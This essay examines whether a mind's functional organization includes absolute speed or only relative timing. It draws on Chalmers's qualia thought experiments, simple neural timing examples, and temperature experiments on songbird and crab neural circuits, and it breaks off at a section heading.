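# Absolute speed and relative timing in the functional organization of a mind

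## Functional organization and the ways its timing can change

Functionalism, in the philosophy of mind, is the view that a mental state is the state it is because of what causes it, how it affects other states, and what behavior results. On this view, the material of the system matters only indirectly, so a computer with the right organization could have a mind just as a brain does. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether this holds for conscious experience as well as for thought and behavior. A smaller question within that argument is about time, since a functional organization can run fast or slowly, steadily or irregularly.

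Suppose a computer simulates a person's brain neuron by neuron, and the simulated person is watching a film of someone clapping. Signals from the sight of the hands and the sound of the clap take separate routes through the brain and then meet, and the person perceives one event. If the computer and the film both run at a tenth of their normal speed, both signals take ten times as long but still meet. If an engineer slows only the route from the eyes, the sound signal arrives first, and the person may report that the clap is out of step with the hands. If the computer runs at a tenth of its normal speed but the film doesn't slow down, the simulation does only as much processing during ten claps as it used to do during one. Someone could call any of these a slowed mind, but whether the mind's organization has survived depends on what counts as organization.

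### Components, states and dependencies

The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defines functional organization as an abstract pattern of causal interaction among a system's components, and perhaps between these and outside inputs and outputs. To specify one, he says, it takes three things:

1. a number of components;
2. for each component, a number of possible states;
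3. a system of dependency relations, which fix how each component's state depends on the previous states of all the components and on the inputs, and how the outputs depend on the previous states.

A physical system has a given functional organization if it divides into the right number of parts, each part has the right number of possible states, and the parts affect one another as the dependency relations require. The parts can be neurons, silicon chips or water pipes.

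Any system has many organizations in this sense, because we can divide it into parts coarsely or finely. At a very coarse level, the brain has two components, its hemispheres. Chalmers therefore requires a "fine enough grain", meaning one fine enough to determine the system's behavioral capacities and dispositions. For the brain, he thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough, and a coarser level might be. Other functionalists choose different levels. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes at least five varieties of functionalism, each of which treats a different level of organization as critical for consciousness.

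The grain clause in Chalmers's definition allows a functional description to include clock time or leave it out. For example, a driver's disposition when a child steps into the road can be described as "brakes within a second", which includes clock time, or simply as "brakes", which does not.

Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance is that any system with the same fine-grained functional organization as a conscious system has qualitatively identical experiences. The two systems must also be in corresponding states at the time, since otherwise a sleeping person would count as sharing an awake twin's experiences. Systems that meet both conditions are functional isomorphs. Chalmers offers the principle as a law of nature. He grants that an unconscious isomorph is conceivable and argues only that none is possible in the actual world. His argument is a thought experiment about replacing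 neurons with chips, in which he sets differences of speed aside as a small loophole.

*A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012, written in 1993) lists changes to a system that preserve its causal pattern. One can move the system, stretch or distort it, replace small parts with others that do the same local job, or replace the links between parts with links that carry the same dependencies. The last item covers any other change that does not alter the pattern of interaction. The stretching is evidently spatial. The list does not separately mention stretching in time, so a slowed system qualifies only if it falls under the last item, which depends on whether durations are part of the pattern.

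### The combinatorial-state automaton

Chalmers also has a formal model, the combinatorial-state automaton (CSA), which makes the question about durations more precise. He developed it partly in reply to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who had argued that any ordinary object implements every simple automaton. Putnam took the successive physical states of an object, such as a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and labeled them A, B, A, B and so on, so that the rock counted as having run a program that alternates between A and B. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, answered that this captures a single run but misses the structure of the program. A system implements a program only if it would move to the right next state from any given state, including states that never occur in the actual run. He also required that the state have parts.

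The state of a CSA is a list of component states, [S1, S2, …, Sn], in which each entry can take a limited number of values. For every component there is a rule:

next value of Si = gi(S1, S2, …, Sn, inputs)

Similar rules determine the outputs. A physical system implements the CSA if it divides into separate regions, one for each component, and the states of these regions cause one another's next states as the rules require. Relative timing depends on this division into parts. A system whose state is a single undivided label only moves from one label to the next, so it contains nothing that an event could be early or late relative to.

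The rules fix which state follows which, but not how long each step takes. A machine that took a nanosecond over each step and a clerk with pencil and paper who took a week would both implement the same CSA. Most of computing leaves out timing in the same way. In *Cyber-Physical Systems*, Edward Lee (2006) criticized computing's abstractions for lacking both the passage of time and concurrency (several things going on at once), though the physical world has both. Lee says in a set of lecture slides that correct execution in all widely used programming languages has nothing to do with how long anything takes. Lee's *Absolutely Positively on Time* adds that none of these languages gives programmers an integrated way to specify timing requirements.

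Marcin Miłkowski (2011), in *Beyond Formal Structure*, treats the omission as a fault in Chalmers's account. He points out that psychologists test hypotheses about mental processes largely by measuring reaction times, and that a purely formal model of a computation cannot represent its speed. One of his examples is the classic work on mental rotation, in which people judge whether two drawings show the same object turned to different angles. He wants a theory of implementation to cover the complete causal mechanism, including its timing. This seems right as an argument about how to explain cognition, but it is weaker as an argument that absolute speed belongs to the organization on which experience depends, because reaction times can be evidence about an organization without being part of it. The mental rotation finding that impressed psychologists was that people take steadily longer to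 answer as the angle grows, and that pattern would remain if every process in the brain took ten times as long.

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) take the milder view that a timing requirement is compatible with the spirit of functionalism. Physical time is one of fourteen challenges they survey to the idea that digital computers could be conscious, or that computational organization determines consciousness. Models of digital computation individuate a computation by its steps, however long each step takes, so a timing requirement strictly conflicts with some definitions. In their view, though, a functionalist can adopt a richer notion of computational process that includes timing.

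A CSA does contain some timing, though. Each component's next state depends on the present states of the others, so all the components move in step. Suppose one component is replaced with a part that takes twice as long to change state. If the rest of the machine waits for it, every step takes longer, but the machine still implements the same CSA. If the rest doesn't wait, the other components act on an out-of-date state, the rules no longer hold, and the machine implements a different CSA. So the formalism specifies how many steps one process takes relative to another, but not how long a step takes.

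### Four ways of changing the timing

The first change to consider is uniform slowdown, in which every process takes k times as long. Let x stand for the complete state of a system, a list of numbers such as the voltages of all its neurons, and let the system obey

dx/dt = f(x)

This says that the present state x determines how fast each number is changing. Suppose x(t) is one history that obeys the equation. Now define a slowed history y(t) = x(t/k), so that with k = 10 the slowed system reaches after ten seconds the state that the original reached after one. By the chain rule of calculus,

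dy/dt = (1/k) · f(x(t/k)) = f(y)/k

The slowed history therefore satisfies the same equation with every rate divided by k. It passes through the same states in the same order, and the ratio between any two intervals is unchanged.

For anyone who thinks that cognition is continuous in time, Chalmers allows differential equations in place of the CSA's step-by-step rules, and describes the result as the discrete version "smoothed out". This complicates organizational invariance, because differential equations specify how fast states change. A system slowed by a factor of k follows f/k instead of f, so a strict reader could say that it has different dependency relations. The natural reply is that dividing every rate by k has the same effect on the equation as choosing another unit of time, and measuring a brain in minutes doesn't change its organization. If we accept this reply, the continuous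 version agrees with the CSA that a uniformly slowed system, cut off from outside inputs, is a functional isomorph of the original, and Chalmers's principle implies that it has the same kind of experience.

Some writers doubt that biological cognition can be separated from its speed so easily. A post on The Brains Blog, *the case against medium independence* (2024), disputes Anderson and Piccinini's claim that properties independent of any particular material "can occur at any spatiotemporal scale". The post objects that biology is efficient because it exploits how matter behaves at one particular scale, so a code that worked at every scale would not be energy efficient at any of them. This is a reason to expect that nobody could run a living brain at a tenth of its speed, but it does not show that a system that did run that way would have a different organization.

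A shared time change is the more general case, in which all processes speed up or slow down together but the factor varies from moment to moment. Replace t/k with any steadily increasing function τ(t), so that y(t) = x(τ(t)). Then

dy/dt = τ′(t) · f(y)

where τ′(t) is the speed of the system at that moment, as a fraction of its old speed. The states and their order are again the same, and events that used to coincide still do. Ratios measured by an outside clock can change. Take events at 1, 2 and 3 seconds, and let the system run at half speed until the second event and at full speed afterwards. The events now fall at 2, 4 and 5 seconds, and two intervals that were equal have become 2 seconds and 1. A clock inside the system, slowing and recovering with everything else, would still show them as equal.

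In a change to one part only, some rates go down and others do not. A small example shows how far this can take a system from its old path. Let two quantities start at 1 and decay, the first at rate 1 and the second at rate 2:

dx1/dt = −x1 and dx2/dt = −2·x2

Then x2 always equals the square of x1, so when x1 has fallen to a half, x2 has fallen to a quarter. Dividing both rates by ten preserves this relation but slows the decay tenfold. Dividing only the first rate by ten makes x2 the twentieth power of x1, so x2 is about one millionth when x1 reaches a half. The system then passes through combinations of states that it did not pass through before, and anything that depends on both quantities may behave differently.

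A uniform slowdown must scale delays as well as rates. If one part of a system responds to what another part was doing d milliseconds ago, a slowdown by a factor of k must lengthen that delay to k·d milliseconds. The derivation fails if even one delay is left unchanged.

The remaining change is relative to the surroundings. Most systems take in something from outside, and the equation becomes dx/dt = f(x, u(t)), where u(t) is the input at time t. The slowed history now obeys

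dy/dt = f(y, u(t/k))/k

so the input must slow down as well. Consider a detector that obeys dx/dt = −x + u, starts at zero and triggers when x reaches 0.5. An input of strength 1 lasting one second takes x to 0.63, and the detector triggers. Slow the detector tenfold and give it the same one-second input, and x gets only to about 0.10. Stretch the input to ten seconds and x reaches 0.63 again.

### A circuit of three neurons

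Neuron C fires if signals from neurons A and B reach it within 1 millisecond of each other. B fires at 0 ms and its signal takes 5 ms to arrive. A fires at 2 ms and its signal takes 3 ms. Both arrive at 5 ms, so C fires.

If everything slows down a thousandfold, B fires at 0 seconds, A fires at 2 seconds, both signals arrive at 5 seconds, and C fires. C's window must also grow a thousandfold, to one second. A narrower window would be enough in this run because the two signals arrive at exactly the same time, but signals that used to arrive half a millisecond apart now arrive half a second apart, and with the old window C would not fire in response to them.

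At the original speeds, doubling only A's delay, from 3 ms to 6 ms, makes A's signal arrive at 8 ms, 3 ms after B's, so C stays silent. This change is far smaller in absolute terms than the thousandfold slowdown, but it alters what the circuit does.

A smaller change to A's delay may not affect the circuit's behavior right away. If the delay rises from 3 ms to 3.8 ms, A's signal arrives at 5.8 ms, still inside the window, and C fires as before. But if A had fired at 2.5 ms instead of 2 ms, its signal would have arrived at 5.5 ms with the old delay, in time for C to fire, and at 6.3 ms with the new one, which is too late. Since Chalmers requires the dependency relations to hold for states that never occur as well as for those that do, the longer delay changes the circuit's organization even when its behavior stays the same.

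The circuit can be written as a CSA with a chain of relay components between each neuron and C. At every step, each relay copies the state of the one before it. With steps of 1 ms, A's chain has three relays and B's has five, and C has one or two more components to record recent arrivals. The rules stay the same if each step takes a second instead. Doubling A's delay, however, adds three relays, which makes it a different CSA. Steps of 1 ms are too coarse to distinguish a delay of 3 ms from one of 3.8 ms, so the "fine enough grain" clause has to apply to time as well as to parts.

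So far A and B have fired on a schedule that slows with the circuit. Suppose instead that two outside clicks trigger them, B's at 0 ms and A's at 2 ms, and that the clicks keep this timing when the circuit slows. With every internal process a thousand times slower, B's signal arrives at 5 seconds and A's at 3.002 seconds. The gap is almost 2 seconds and the window is 1 second, so C does not fire. The circuit still follows the same rules, and clicks two seconds apart would still make C fire. But the timing of its input has changed relative to its own steps, and from then on its state no longer corresponds to the original's. Organizational invariance therefore does not guarantee that the experiences match.

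J. Brendan Ritchie and Colin Klein, in *Computing in the nick of time*, argue that for many computing tasks, matching the timing of the surroundings is part of the task. Their example is Pac-Man for the Atari 2600, a home video-game console. The console had no memory set aside for the picture, so its processor had to alter the background while the television's electron beam was drawing it, at one line every 63.6 microseconds. Performing the right operations in the right order, but too early or too late, would have ruined the game. Ritchie and Klein describe such systems as sensitive to absolute time. In the Atari's case, though, a correct picture depends on the ratio between the processor's speed and the television's. If both slowed by the same factor, every change to the background would still land in its place, although a player who had not slowed would notice the difference.

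In the table, the rows for uniform slowdown and shared time change assume that any inputs stretch along with the system.

| Change | Order of events inside | Ratios of intervals inside | Absolute durations | Match with the surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform slowdown | Same | Same | All longer by the factor k | Kept only if the surroundings slow by k too |
| Shared time change, varying factor | Same | Can differ by an outside clock; same by a clock inside the system | Different | Kept only if the surroundings vary in step |
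| Change in one part only | May differ | Different | Different in that part and wherever its effects reach | Altered for whatever depends on that part |
| Change relative to the surroundings | May differ once an input comes at a new point in the processing | May differ from the same point on | Same until then if only the surroundings change speed | Lost |

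## A neural circuit replaced by a slower chip

Chalmers supports organizational invariance with two thought experiments in which silicon chips take over the work of neurons. Both depend on each chip doing exactly what its neuron did, and a chip that does it more slowly breaks that condition. Chalmers deals with differences of speed in a few sentences near the end of his Dancing Qualia argument. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.)

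### Dancing Qualia

The argument is a reductio. It assumes the opposite of what Chalmers believes and derives something hard to accept.

1. Suppose that Ann and a silicon system are functional isomorphs and that both are looking at an apple. Ann sees red. The silicon system sees blue because it consists of silicon.
2. Build a series of systems between the two by replacing Ann's neurons with chips, ten percent of the brain at a time. Ten unnoticeable steps could not lead from red to blue, so somewhere in the series two neighbors have noticeably different experiences. For simplicity, let one of them be Ann and call the other Bill. Bill sees blue, and he differs from Ann only in having silicon in place of one neural circuit.
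3. Install a copy of Bill's silicon circuit in Ann's head as a backup, with a switch. Both circuits receive signals from the rest of her brain, so both stay up to date, but only one at a time sends signals back.
4. Flip the switch. Ann is now just like Bill, apart from some neural tissue that no longer does anything, so she sees blue. Flip it again and she sees red. Her qualia "dance" before her eyes.
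5. Ann notices nothing. Her brain has the same functional organization as it would have had without the flip, so she has no new tendency to exclaim, hesitate or think that something strange is going on.

Ann is rational and paying attention, yet she cannot tell that the apple keeps changing color for her. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he rejects the assumption that led to it. He adds that if this could happen, it might be happening to all of us now, since the molecules in a brain change constantly while their functional role stays the same.

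He admits that the argument does not exclude differences too slight to notice or at the edge of attention. It also has exceptions for history and speed. If an isomorph is much faster or slower than the original, we can't put a circuit from one into the other and expect it to work normally. We can still do the experiment on a slowed-down or speeded-up version of the system, so he says he has at most left open "the possibility that a change in speed might invert qualia". He thinks it would be arbitrary for speed to do this when nothing else could.

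### A slow circuit in a normal-speed brain

Suppose Ann's neural circuit takes 50 milliseconds to pass the color of whatever she is looking at to the rest of her brain, and the silicon backup takes 500. She watches a screen that turns from red to green with a click. With the silicon circuit connected, the new color reaches the rest of her brain long after other circuits have processed the click, so Ann may well say that the color lags behind the sound.

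This breaks step 5. Ann's brain no longer works as it would have without the flip, so nothing prevents her from noticing a change in her experience, and it would not be absurd for her to report one. If she reports no change, that isn't evidence for organizational invariance, because the principle applies only to isomorphs, and Ann with the slow circuit is not an isomorph of Ann without it.

A fast chip causes less trouble than a slow one. If a silicon circuit takes 1 millisecond to do what the neurons did in 50, an engineer can delay each result by 49 milliseconds so that it reaches the rest of the brain on time. A slow circuit can't be fixed this way, because it would have to deliver results before computing them. The engineer could divide the work among many slow chips running in parallel, but the circuit as a whole would then run at the speed of the original neurons. Such fixes extend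 the argument to more kinds of hardware, but only by removing the difference in speed.

Chalmers's own way around the problem is to change the speed of everything. Write E(neural, 1) for the experience of the neural system at its normal speed, and E(silicon, 10) for that of the silicon system when every process takes ten times as long. Switching between circuits of equal speed supports two equations:

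E(neural, 1) = E(silicon, 1)

E(neural, 10) = E(silicon, 10)

It does not support E(neural, 1) = E(neural, 10), because that would require a normal circuit and a slow one that could both do the same job in the same brain. If every normal-speed system saw the apple as red and every slow one saw it as blue, all of Chalmers's switching experiments would still come out as he expects.

So the loophole is real, and Chalmers objects to it as arbitrary. That objection seems fair for colors, since slowness has no more to do with blue than with red. It is less persuasive about whether there is any experience at all. Someone who thinks of experience as a physical process with a pace of its own might find it natural that a brain running a million times too slowly has none. Chalmers says that Dancing Qualia works against absent experience as well as inverted experience, so the exception for speed must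 apply in both cases. But he has a second argument against absent experience.

### A series of ever slower systems

In the Fading Qualia argument, Chalmers assumes that a silicon isomorph, called Robot, has no experience. Chips replace a person's neurons one by one until the person has become a copy of Robot. Somewhere along the way, experience must either vanish suddenly or fade. If it vanishes suddenly, replacing one neuron takes the person from rich experience to none, and Chalmers says this would require a discontinuity in the laws of nature unlike any we know of.

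If experience fades during the replacement, then Joe, who is halfway through it, sees the bright red and yellow uniforms at a basketball game as tepid pink and murky brown, and hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble. But Joe is an isomorph of the original person, so he talks about the vivid colors and complains about the noise. On a functional account of belief, he also believes what he says. Chalmers thinks it very unlikely that a rational being whose mind is working normally could be so wrong about his own experience.

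In an earlier version of the fading by the philosopher John Searle, the patient realizes that he is going blind, tries to say so, and hears his own voice report a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain could be the basis of this new belief, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before.

He says that the argument extends to isomorphs that differ in shape, size and material, provided we can construct a sequence of intermediate cases with the same functional organization. He doesn't mention speed here, but we can easily construct such a sequence for it. Every process in each system takes 1 percent longer than in the system before, and the inputs are slowed to match. After 232 steps the slowdown is tenfold, and after 695 it is a thousandfold. The order of events and the ratios between intervals stay the same. If absolute speed is not part of the organization,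 all these systems are isomorphs. If the slowest has no experience, either an extra 1 percent ended experience at some step, or the series contains a slow Joe who is wrong about nearly everything he sees.

Chalmers describes a similar series but doesn't comment on the speed. He imagines tiny people replacing the neurons and then "doubling up" on their tasks, until one person does all the work and keeps written records of the state of each component. He concludes that even this system would have experiences. But a person who handles two neurons needs twice as long for each step unless he works twice as fast, and everyone else has to wait for him or the signals get out of order. At one second per neuron, the last person would need about 3,200 years to advance a whole brain of 10¹¹ neurons by one step.

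Against the Fading Qualia argument, Ned Block objects that Joe's mind is not working normally, since his introspection gives him the wrong answer every time. In Block's view, saying that an isomorph of a healthy person must be healthy assumes what Chalmers needs to prove. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports this objection and develops another, which supposes that a conscious experience is a particular pattern of activity involving the whole brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. In the middle of the series, it is therefore indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience, and he definitely has no other. He never has dim experiences that he takes to be bright, and there is no one neuron whose replacement we can truly say ended his experience. Mogensen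 compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers gradually turn into gold. At some stage it is indeterminate whether the statue is a bronze of Aristotle, but it is never a bronze of anyone else.

This reply loses its original basis when it is applied to speed. In a series of slower and slower brains, every member is entirely neural, so none is a borderline case of a brain. The opponent has to say that activity counts as the right kind only if it is fast enough, and that "fast enough" has no sharp boundary. This position is coherent, but the opponent needs a reason to think that clock time matters, and a theory on which experience requires neurons does not provide one.

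Another escape is to accept that experience can vanish suddenly and explain how. Sebastián and Martínez proposed a way in 2024, which Mogensen describes. Let H measure how vivid an experience is, let L reflect the number of active neurons, and suppose that

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

Below a critical value of L, H can settle only at zero, so losing a few more neurons could end the experience. Mogensen objects that the two give no reason to think vividness obeys such an equation, and that H would still pass through all the values on its way down. A further problem is that a uniform slowdown would not push the system below the critical value. Dividing the right-hand side of the equation by k changes how quickly H moves but not where it settles, and L stays the same because every neuron is still there.

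The series of slower systems, then, does about as well as the original series of chips against the claim that slow systems have no experience. It does not work against inversion, the possibility that Chalmers explicitly left open, for a reason he gives when discussing neurons. If the apple's color drifts from red through purple to blue along the series, nobody in the middle is badly mistaken, because they say that they see strong, distinct colors and they do. According to Mogensen, Chalmers ranked Dancing Qualia above Fading Qualia in 1996 but now thinks Fading Qualia is the stronger argument. This helps little with the question about speed, because only Dancing Qualia is any use against inversion.

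### One subject with a speed control

Swapping a single circuit could not switch Ann between a normal brain and a slow one. But suppose Ann is a computer simulation, and an engineer slows down the whole machine while she looks at a simulated apple. The apple slows down with her, and she goes through the same states she would have gone through otherwise, so she notices nothing. If slow systems saw blue where normal ones saw red, her experience of the apple would change from red to blue and back as the engineer lowered and restored the speed, without her noticing.

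This is close to Dancing Qualia, but the change now affects every part of her. Chalmers limits the replaced circuit to about a tenth of the brain, or at most a quarter, because if half were replaced, one could reasonably say that flipping the switch creates a new person, who wouldn't be expected to notice a difference. With the speed control, the engineer replaces nothing. The same chips hold the same memories before and after, and we don't usually think that a laptop becomes a different laptop when it slows down to save its battery.

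A more serious difficulty comes from an objection to the original argument. In *Let's Dance!*, van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) argue that a person's experience can change without the person experiencing the change. To notice that the apple has turned blue, Ann has to compare it with the apple she remembers. They think that remembering a color uses some of the same mechanisms in the visual cortex as seeing one, so if a silicon cortex makes her see blue, it also makes her remember blue, and as far as she can tell the apple was always blue. To make this clearer, they imagine replacing the entire brain at every flip, so that the new brain has no access to what the old one experienced.

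In the original experiment, whether this objection succeeds depends partly on which tenth of the brain is silicon and whether that tenth also handles memory. The speed control removes this uncertainty because it slows memory along with everything else, so the objection is strongest when the change is one of speed. Even then, the objection implies that a person's whole visual world, memories included, could change color over and over without leaving a trace. Van Heuveln and colleagues would not find that absurd, and against someone who agrees with them, Chalmers has only his point about arbitrariness left.

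### Whether a slowed twin is an isomorph

So far, a brain slowed as a whole has counted as a functional isomorph. Chalmers's list of changes that preserve a system's causal pattern does not settle whether it should. But when he makes the exception for speed, he writes of "an isomorph" that is "much faster or slower than the original system", so he evidently does not treat speed as part of functional organization.

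Miłkowski, who wants a theory of implementation to include timing, also asks whether people do a given task serially or in parallel. The two kinds of process may compute the same mathematical function, and psychologists use timing to help tell them apart. For example, a machine that checks eight items one after another, at 10 milliseconds each, takes as long as a machine that checks all eight at once in 80 milliseconds. With four items, the serial machine needs 40 milliseconds and the parallel one still needs 80. Miłkowski does not think a better formalism would solve the problem, because any abstract model of computation leaves out the speed of the hardware.

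Chalmers could reply that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is also defined without specifying how long a step takes. This seems a reasonable defense of the CSA as an account of computation. The formalism still distinguishes the serial and parallel algorithms as different CSAs, because the machines' components go through different states. But it doesn't include the figures of 10 and 80 milliseconds, so a psychologist who wants to predict reaction times has to add them.

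Mogensen reports in *Welfare and Felt Duration* that defenders of computational theories of mind do much the same, supplementing the model with assumptions about how long the brain takes over each operation. His own view is that we should presume any model of the basis of consciousness that leaves out time to be incomplete, because conscious experience unfolds in time. He is probably right, but a complete model might only need to specify the order and relative length of processes, both of which stay the same in a slowed twin.

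Chalmers also requires isomorphs to be in corresponding states "at the time in question". Suppose Ann and a twin who runs at a tenth of her speed start in the same state at noon. Ten seconds later, Ann is in a state that her twin won't reach until 100 seconds past noon. If "the time in question" means the same clock time, the twin generally stops being Ann's isomorph as soon as they start, just as a sleeping twin is not her isomorph. But this reading would also exclude a perfect copy of Ann that runs at full speed and starts an hour late, and it would be strange if an hour's delay put the copy's experiences in doubt.

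Mogensen states the principle as "corresponding states at corresponding times". This can cover the late copy, and also the slowed twin if we let ten of the twin's seconds correspond to one of Ann's. Under the principle, the twin at 100 seconds past noon then has the kind of experience that Ann had at 10 seconds past. Mogensen also requires the two systems to have exactly the same behavioral capacities. The twin can't catch a ball that Ann could catch, so she meets this condition only if her ball travels at a tenth of the speed.

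The phrase "corresponding times" leaves open which times correspond. Writing about welfare, Mogensen shows that matching the moments of two lives by the clock favors the view that clock time is what counts, while matching them by how much each person has lived through favors the opposite view. Allowing any matching does not solve the problem. He imagines one mind that feels a constant pain for one second and another that feels the same pain for two. If each moment t of the shorter pain is matched with moment 2t of the longer one, the two are the same at every matched moment, although the longer pain is surely worse.

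Functional isomorphs have to meet a stricter standard than this, because their dependency relations must match too, including those for states that never occur. But Mogensen's example shows a limit to what we can infer from the matching. If Ann has a headache, organizational invariance implies that her slowed twin has the same kind of headache at the corresponding times. The twin's headache lasts ten times as long by the clock, but invariance implies neither that it is ten times as bad as Ann's nor that it is only as bad.

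The matching must also be the same for every part of the system. Otherwise we could ignore the chip's delay by pairing its state at 500 milliseconds with the neural circuit's state at 50, and pairing everything else in Ann's brain with itself. The delay matters because the rest of her brain responds to the signals present at the time, and the chip's have not arrived yet. If all the parts share one matching, events that coincide in Ann must also coincide in her isomorph. They do in a brain that is slow throughout, but not in a normal-speed brain with one slow circuit.

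## Songbird and crab circuits slowed by cooling

Neuroscientists can cool a small part of a living brain by a few degrees, but they cannot slow a whole brain the way an engineer slows a computer. Ion channels, the pores that carry electrical currents across a neuron's membrane, open and close more slowly in the cold, and signals take longer to pass between neurons. Cooling experiments test whether a neural circuit can run at a different speed and still do the same things in the same order, as the idea of a slowed brain assumes. They measure behavior and circuit activity, so they give no direct evidence about experience.

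### The song of the zebra finch

An adult zebra finch sings a motif that lasts half a second to a second and repeats it several times in a row. The motif consists of syllables of about 100 milliseconds each, and the sound within a syllable can change in 10 milliseconds. A brain area called HVC sends signals to another called RA, which sends signals to the neurons that control the vocal muscles and to areas that control breathing.

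Long and Fee (2008), in *Using temperature to analyse temporal dynamics in the songbird motor pathway*, asked whether different areas control the timing of motifs, syllables and the detail within syllables. They fitted ten birds with a 0.7-gram device that cooled HVC on both sides of the brain by several degrees and changed the temperature of RA by no more than half a degree. All ten sang more slowly. Their motifs lasted between 16.9 and 44.9 percent longer, depending on the bird, whereas a motif normally varies in length by only about 1 percent. Over the first 6.5°C of cooling, the stretch grew roughly in proportion to the drop in temperature, and it was similar at every timescale:

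| What the researchers timed | Average increase per °C of cooling |
|---|---|
| Detail within syllables | 2.88% |
| From the start of one syllable to the start of the next | 3.05% |
| From the start of one motif to the start of the next | 3.19% |
| Silent gaps between syllables | 3.70% |

Cooling HVC stretched both the syllables and the motifs, which would not have happened if HVC timed only the syllables and another area timed the motifs. The acoustic structure of the song changed only slightly, as when a musician plays the same notes at a slower tempo.

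Only HVC was cooled, and the rest of the bird stayed close to its normal temperature. In the circuit of three neurons, a change in one part made two signals miss each other. The song survives because HVC sets the pace for everything after it. Long and Fee suggest that activity passes along a chain of the HVC neurons that send signals to RA. Each neuron fires one burst of about 6 milliseconds at its own moment in the motif. Cooling slows every step slightly, and the delays accumulate. RA and the muscles respond to each burst as it comes. If they take 15 milliseconds to respond, every sound comes 15 milliseconds after its burst, so the intervals between sounds match the intervals between bursts.

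In four similar tests, Long and Fee cooled RA by about 10°C. The song slowed slightly, but the device also cooled HVC by about 30 percent as much, which explained all of the slowing. The cold did affect RA, since the steady firing of its neurons became about 2.5 times slower in anesthetized birds. So slowing part of a brain need not slow the animal's behavior if the timing comes from somewhere else.

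When the researchers cooled HVC on only one side, in four birds, the song slowed by an intermediate amount and less evenly. With the left side cold, 71 percent of song segments did not stretch significantly, compared with 43 percent with the right side cold and 14 percent with both sides cold. Some segments stretched only when the left side was cold and others only when the right side was, so control of the tempo seems to alternate between the two sides. The sides must also resynchronize several times during a motif, because otherwise they would have been more than a syllable apart by the end, and the song sounded normal. This resembles the slow chip in Ann's brain, except that here the normal-speed side evidently waits for the slow one, which preserved the order of the sounds but not the ratios between their lengths.

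Even when HVC is cooled on both sides, the stretching has limits. A finch sings a few short introductory notes before the motif, and *Zebra Finch Introductory Notes Become Song-Like But Have Different Timing* (2026) cites a finding that cooling HVC stretches these notes only 70 percent as much as it stretches song syllables. *Temperature Induced Syllable Breaking Unveils Nonlinearly Interacting Timescales in Birdsong Motor Pathway* (2013) reports that in seven male canaries, syllables stretched as HVC cooled by up to 5°C, but with more cooling many of the complex ones broke into shorter pieces.

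*A circular model for song motor control in Serinus canaria* argues that this could not happen if HVC only sent signals down to the areas below it. In its model, signals also travel back up to HVC. When cooling lengthens HVC's bursts and slightly delays them, the model produces broken syllables like those of the real birds. In such a loop, the cold area has to stay synchronized with the warm areas that send signals back to it, and slowing only one side eventually changes what the bird sings.

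Brain temperature also changes naturally. Aronov and Fee (2012), in *Natural Changes in Brain Temperature Underlie Variations in Song Tempo*, found that a male finch's brain warms when he meets a female, and that this warming largely explains why he sings faster to her than he does alone.

### The crab's pyloric rhythm

Unlike a zebra finch, which normally keeps its brain warm, the crab *Cancer borealis* cannot control its temperature, which can go from 8°C to 24°C within a day in shallow summer water. A small cluster of neurons, the stomatogastric ganglion, drives the crab's stomach muscles. It produces several patterns, including the pyloric rhythm, which helps filter food. In each cycle of this rhythm, three groups of neurons, PD, LP and PY, fire in turn. The phase of an event is its delay from the start of the PD burst, divided by the length of the cycle. If LP begins to fire 0.4 seconds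 into a one-second cycle, its phase is 0.4.

Tang, Goeritz and colleagues (2010), in *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern*, dissected the stomach's nervous system out of crabs and gradually warmed seven of these preparations from 7°C to 23°C. The rhythm sped up from 0.7 to 2.9 cycles per second, but the points in the cycle at which the three groups of neurons started and stopped firing did not change significantly, suggesting that cold slows the whole firing pattern uniformly. When the researchers scaled recordings of the neurons' voltages to the same cycle length, the curves from different temperatures nearly coincided.

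This is surprising because temperature does not affect all biological processes equally. Biologists describe the effect with a coefficient, Q10, which is the factor by which a rate grows when the temperature rises by 10°C:

Q10 = rate at (T + 10°C) / rate at T

A temperature change of ΔT degrees multiplies the rate by Q10^(ΔT/10). A process with a Q10 of 1 is unaffected by temperature, and many biological processes have a Q10 of about 2.

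Suppose that signals from two neurons, A and B, each take 100 milliseconds to reach neuron C at 20°C, but that A's route has a Q10 of 2 and B's has a Q10 of 3. At 10°C, A's signal takes 200 milliseconds and B's takes 300, so signals that used to arrive together now arrive 100 milliseconds apart. Cooling by just one degree, to 19°C, lengthens A's travel time to 107.2 milliseconds and B's to 111.6, a gap of 4.4 milliseconds. If C fires only when the signals arrive within a millisecond of each other, as in the earlier example, one degree of cooling stops it from firing.

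The components of the crab's circuit differ by more than this. Tang and colleagues measured a Q10 of 1.56 for how easily current flows through the LP neuron's membrane, and of 3.78 for how quickly one of its potassium currents, I_A, shuts off. A process with a Q10 of 3.78 becomes 8.4 times faster over 16 degrees of warming, while the rhythm became only about four times faster, so I_A took about half as much of the cycle to shut off at 23°C as at 7°C. The neurons kept firing with the same relative timing even though the relative timing of the processes that produce the firing changed.

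Tang and colleagues explain this by two currents with opposing effects. Other neurons inhibit LP in every cycle, and LP fires again on the rebound. I_h makes it fire sooner, and I_A makes it fire later. Both currents become larger and faster at similar rates as the crab warms up, so the effects of these changes roughly cancel.

In *Ih Block Reveals Separation of Timescales in Pyloric Rhythm Response to Temperature*, Schapiro, Rittenberg and colleagues (2024) blocked I_h with cesium and warmed the circuit from 11°C to 21°C. With I_h blocked, LP started and stopped progressively earlier in the cycle as the temperature rose. The block also lowered the Q10 of the rhythm's frequency from about 1.75 to about 1.35. This is good evidence that constant phase depends on particular currents and is not automatic in every circuit of neurons.

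### What it takes to keep the phases constant

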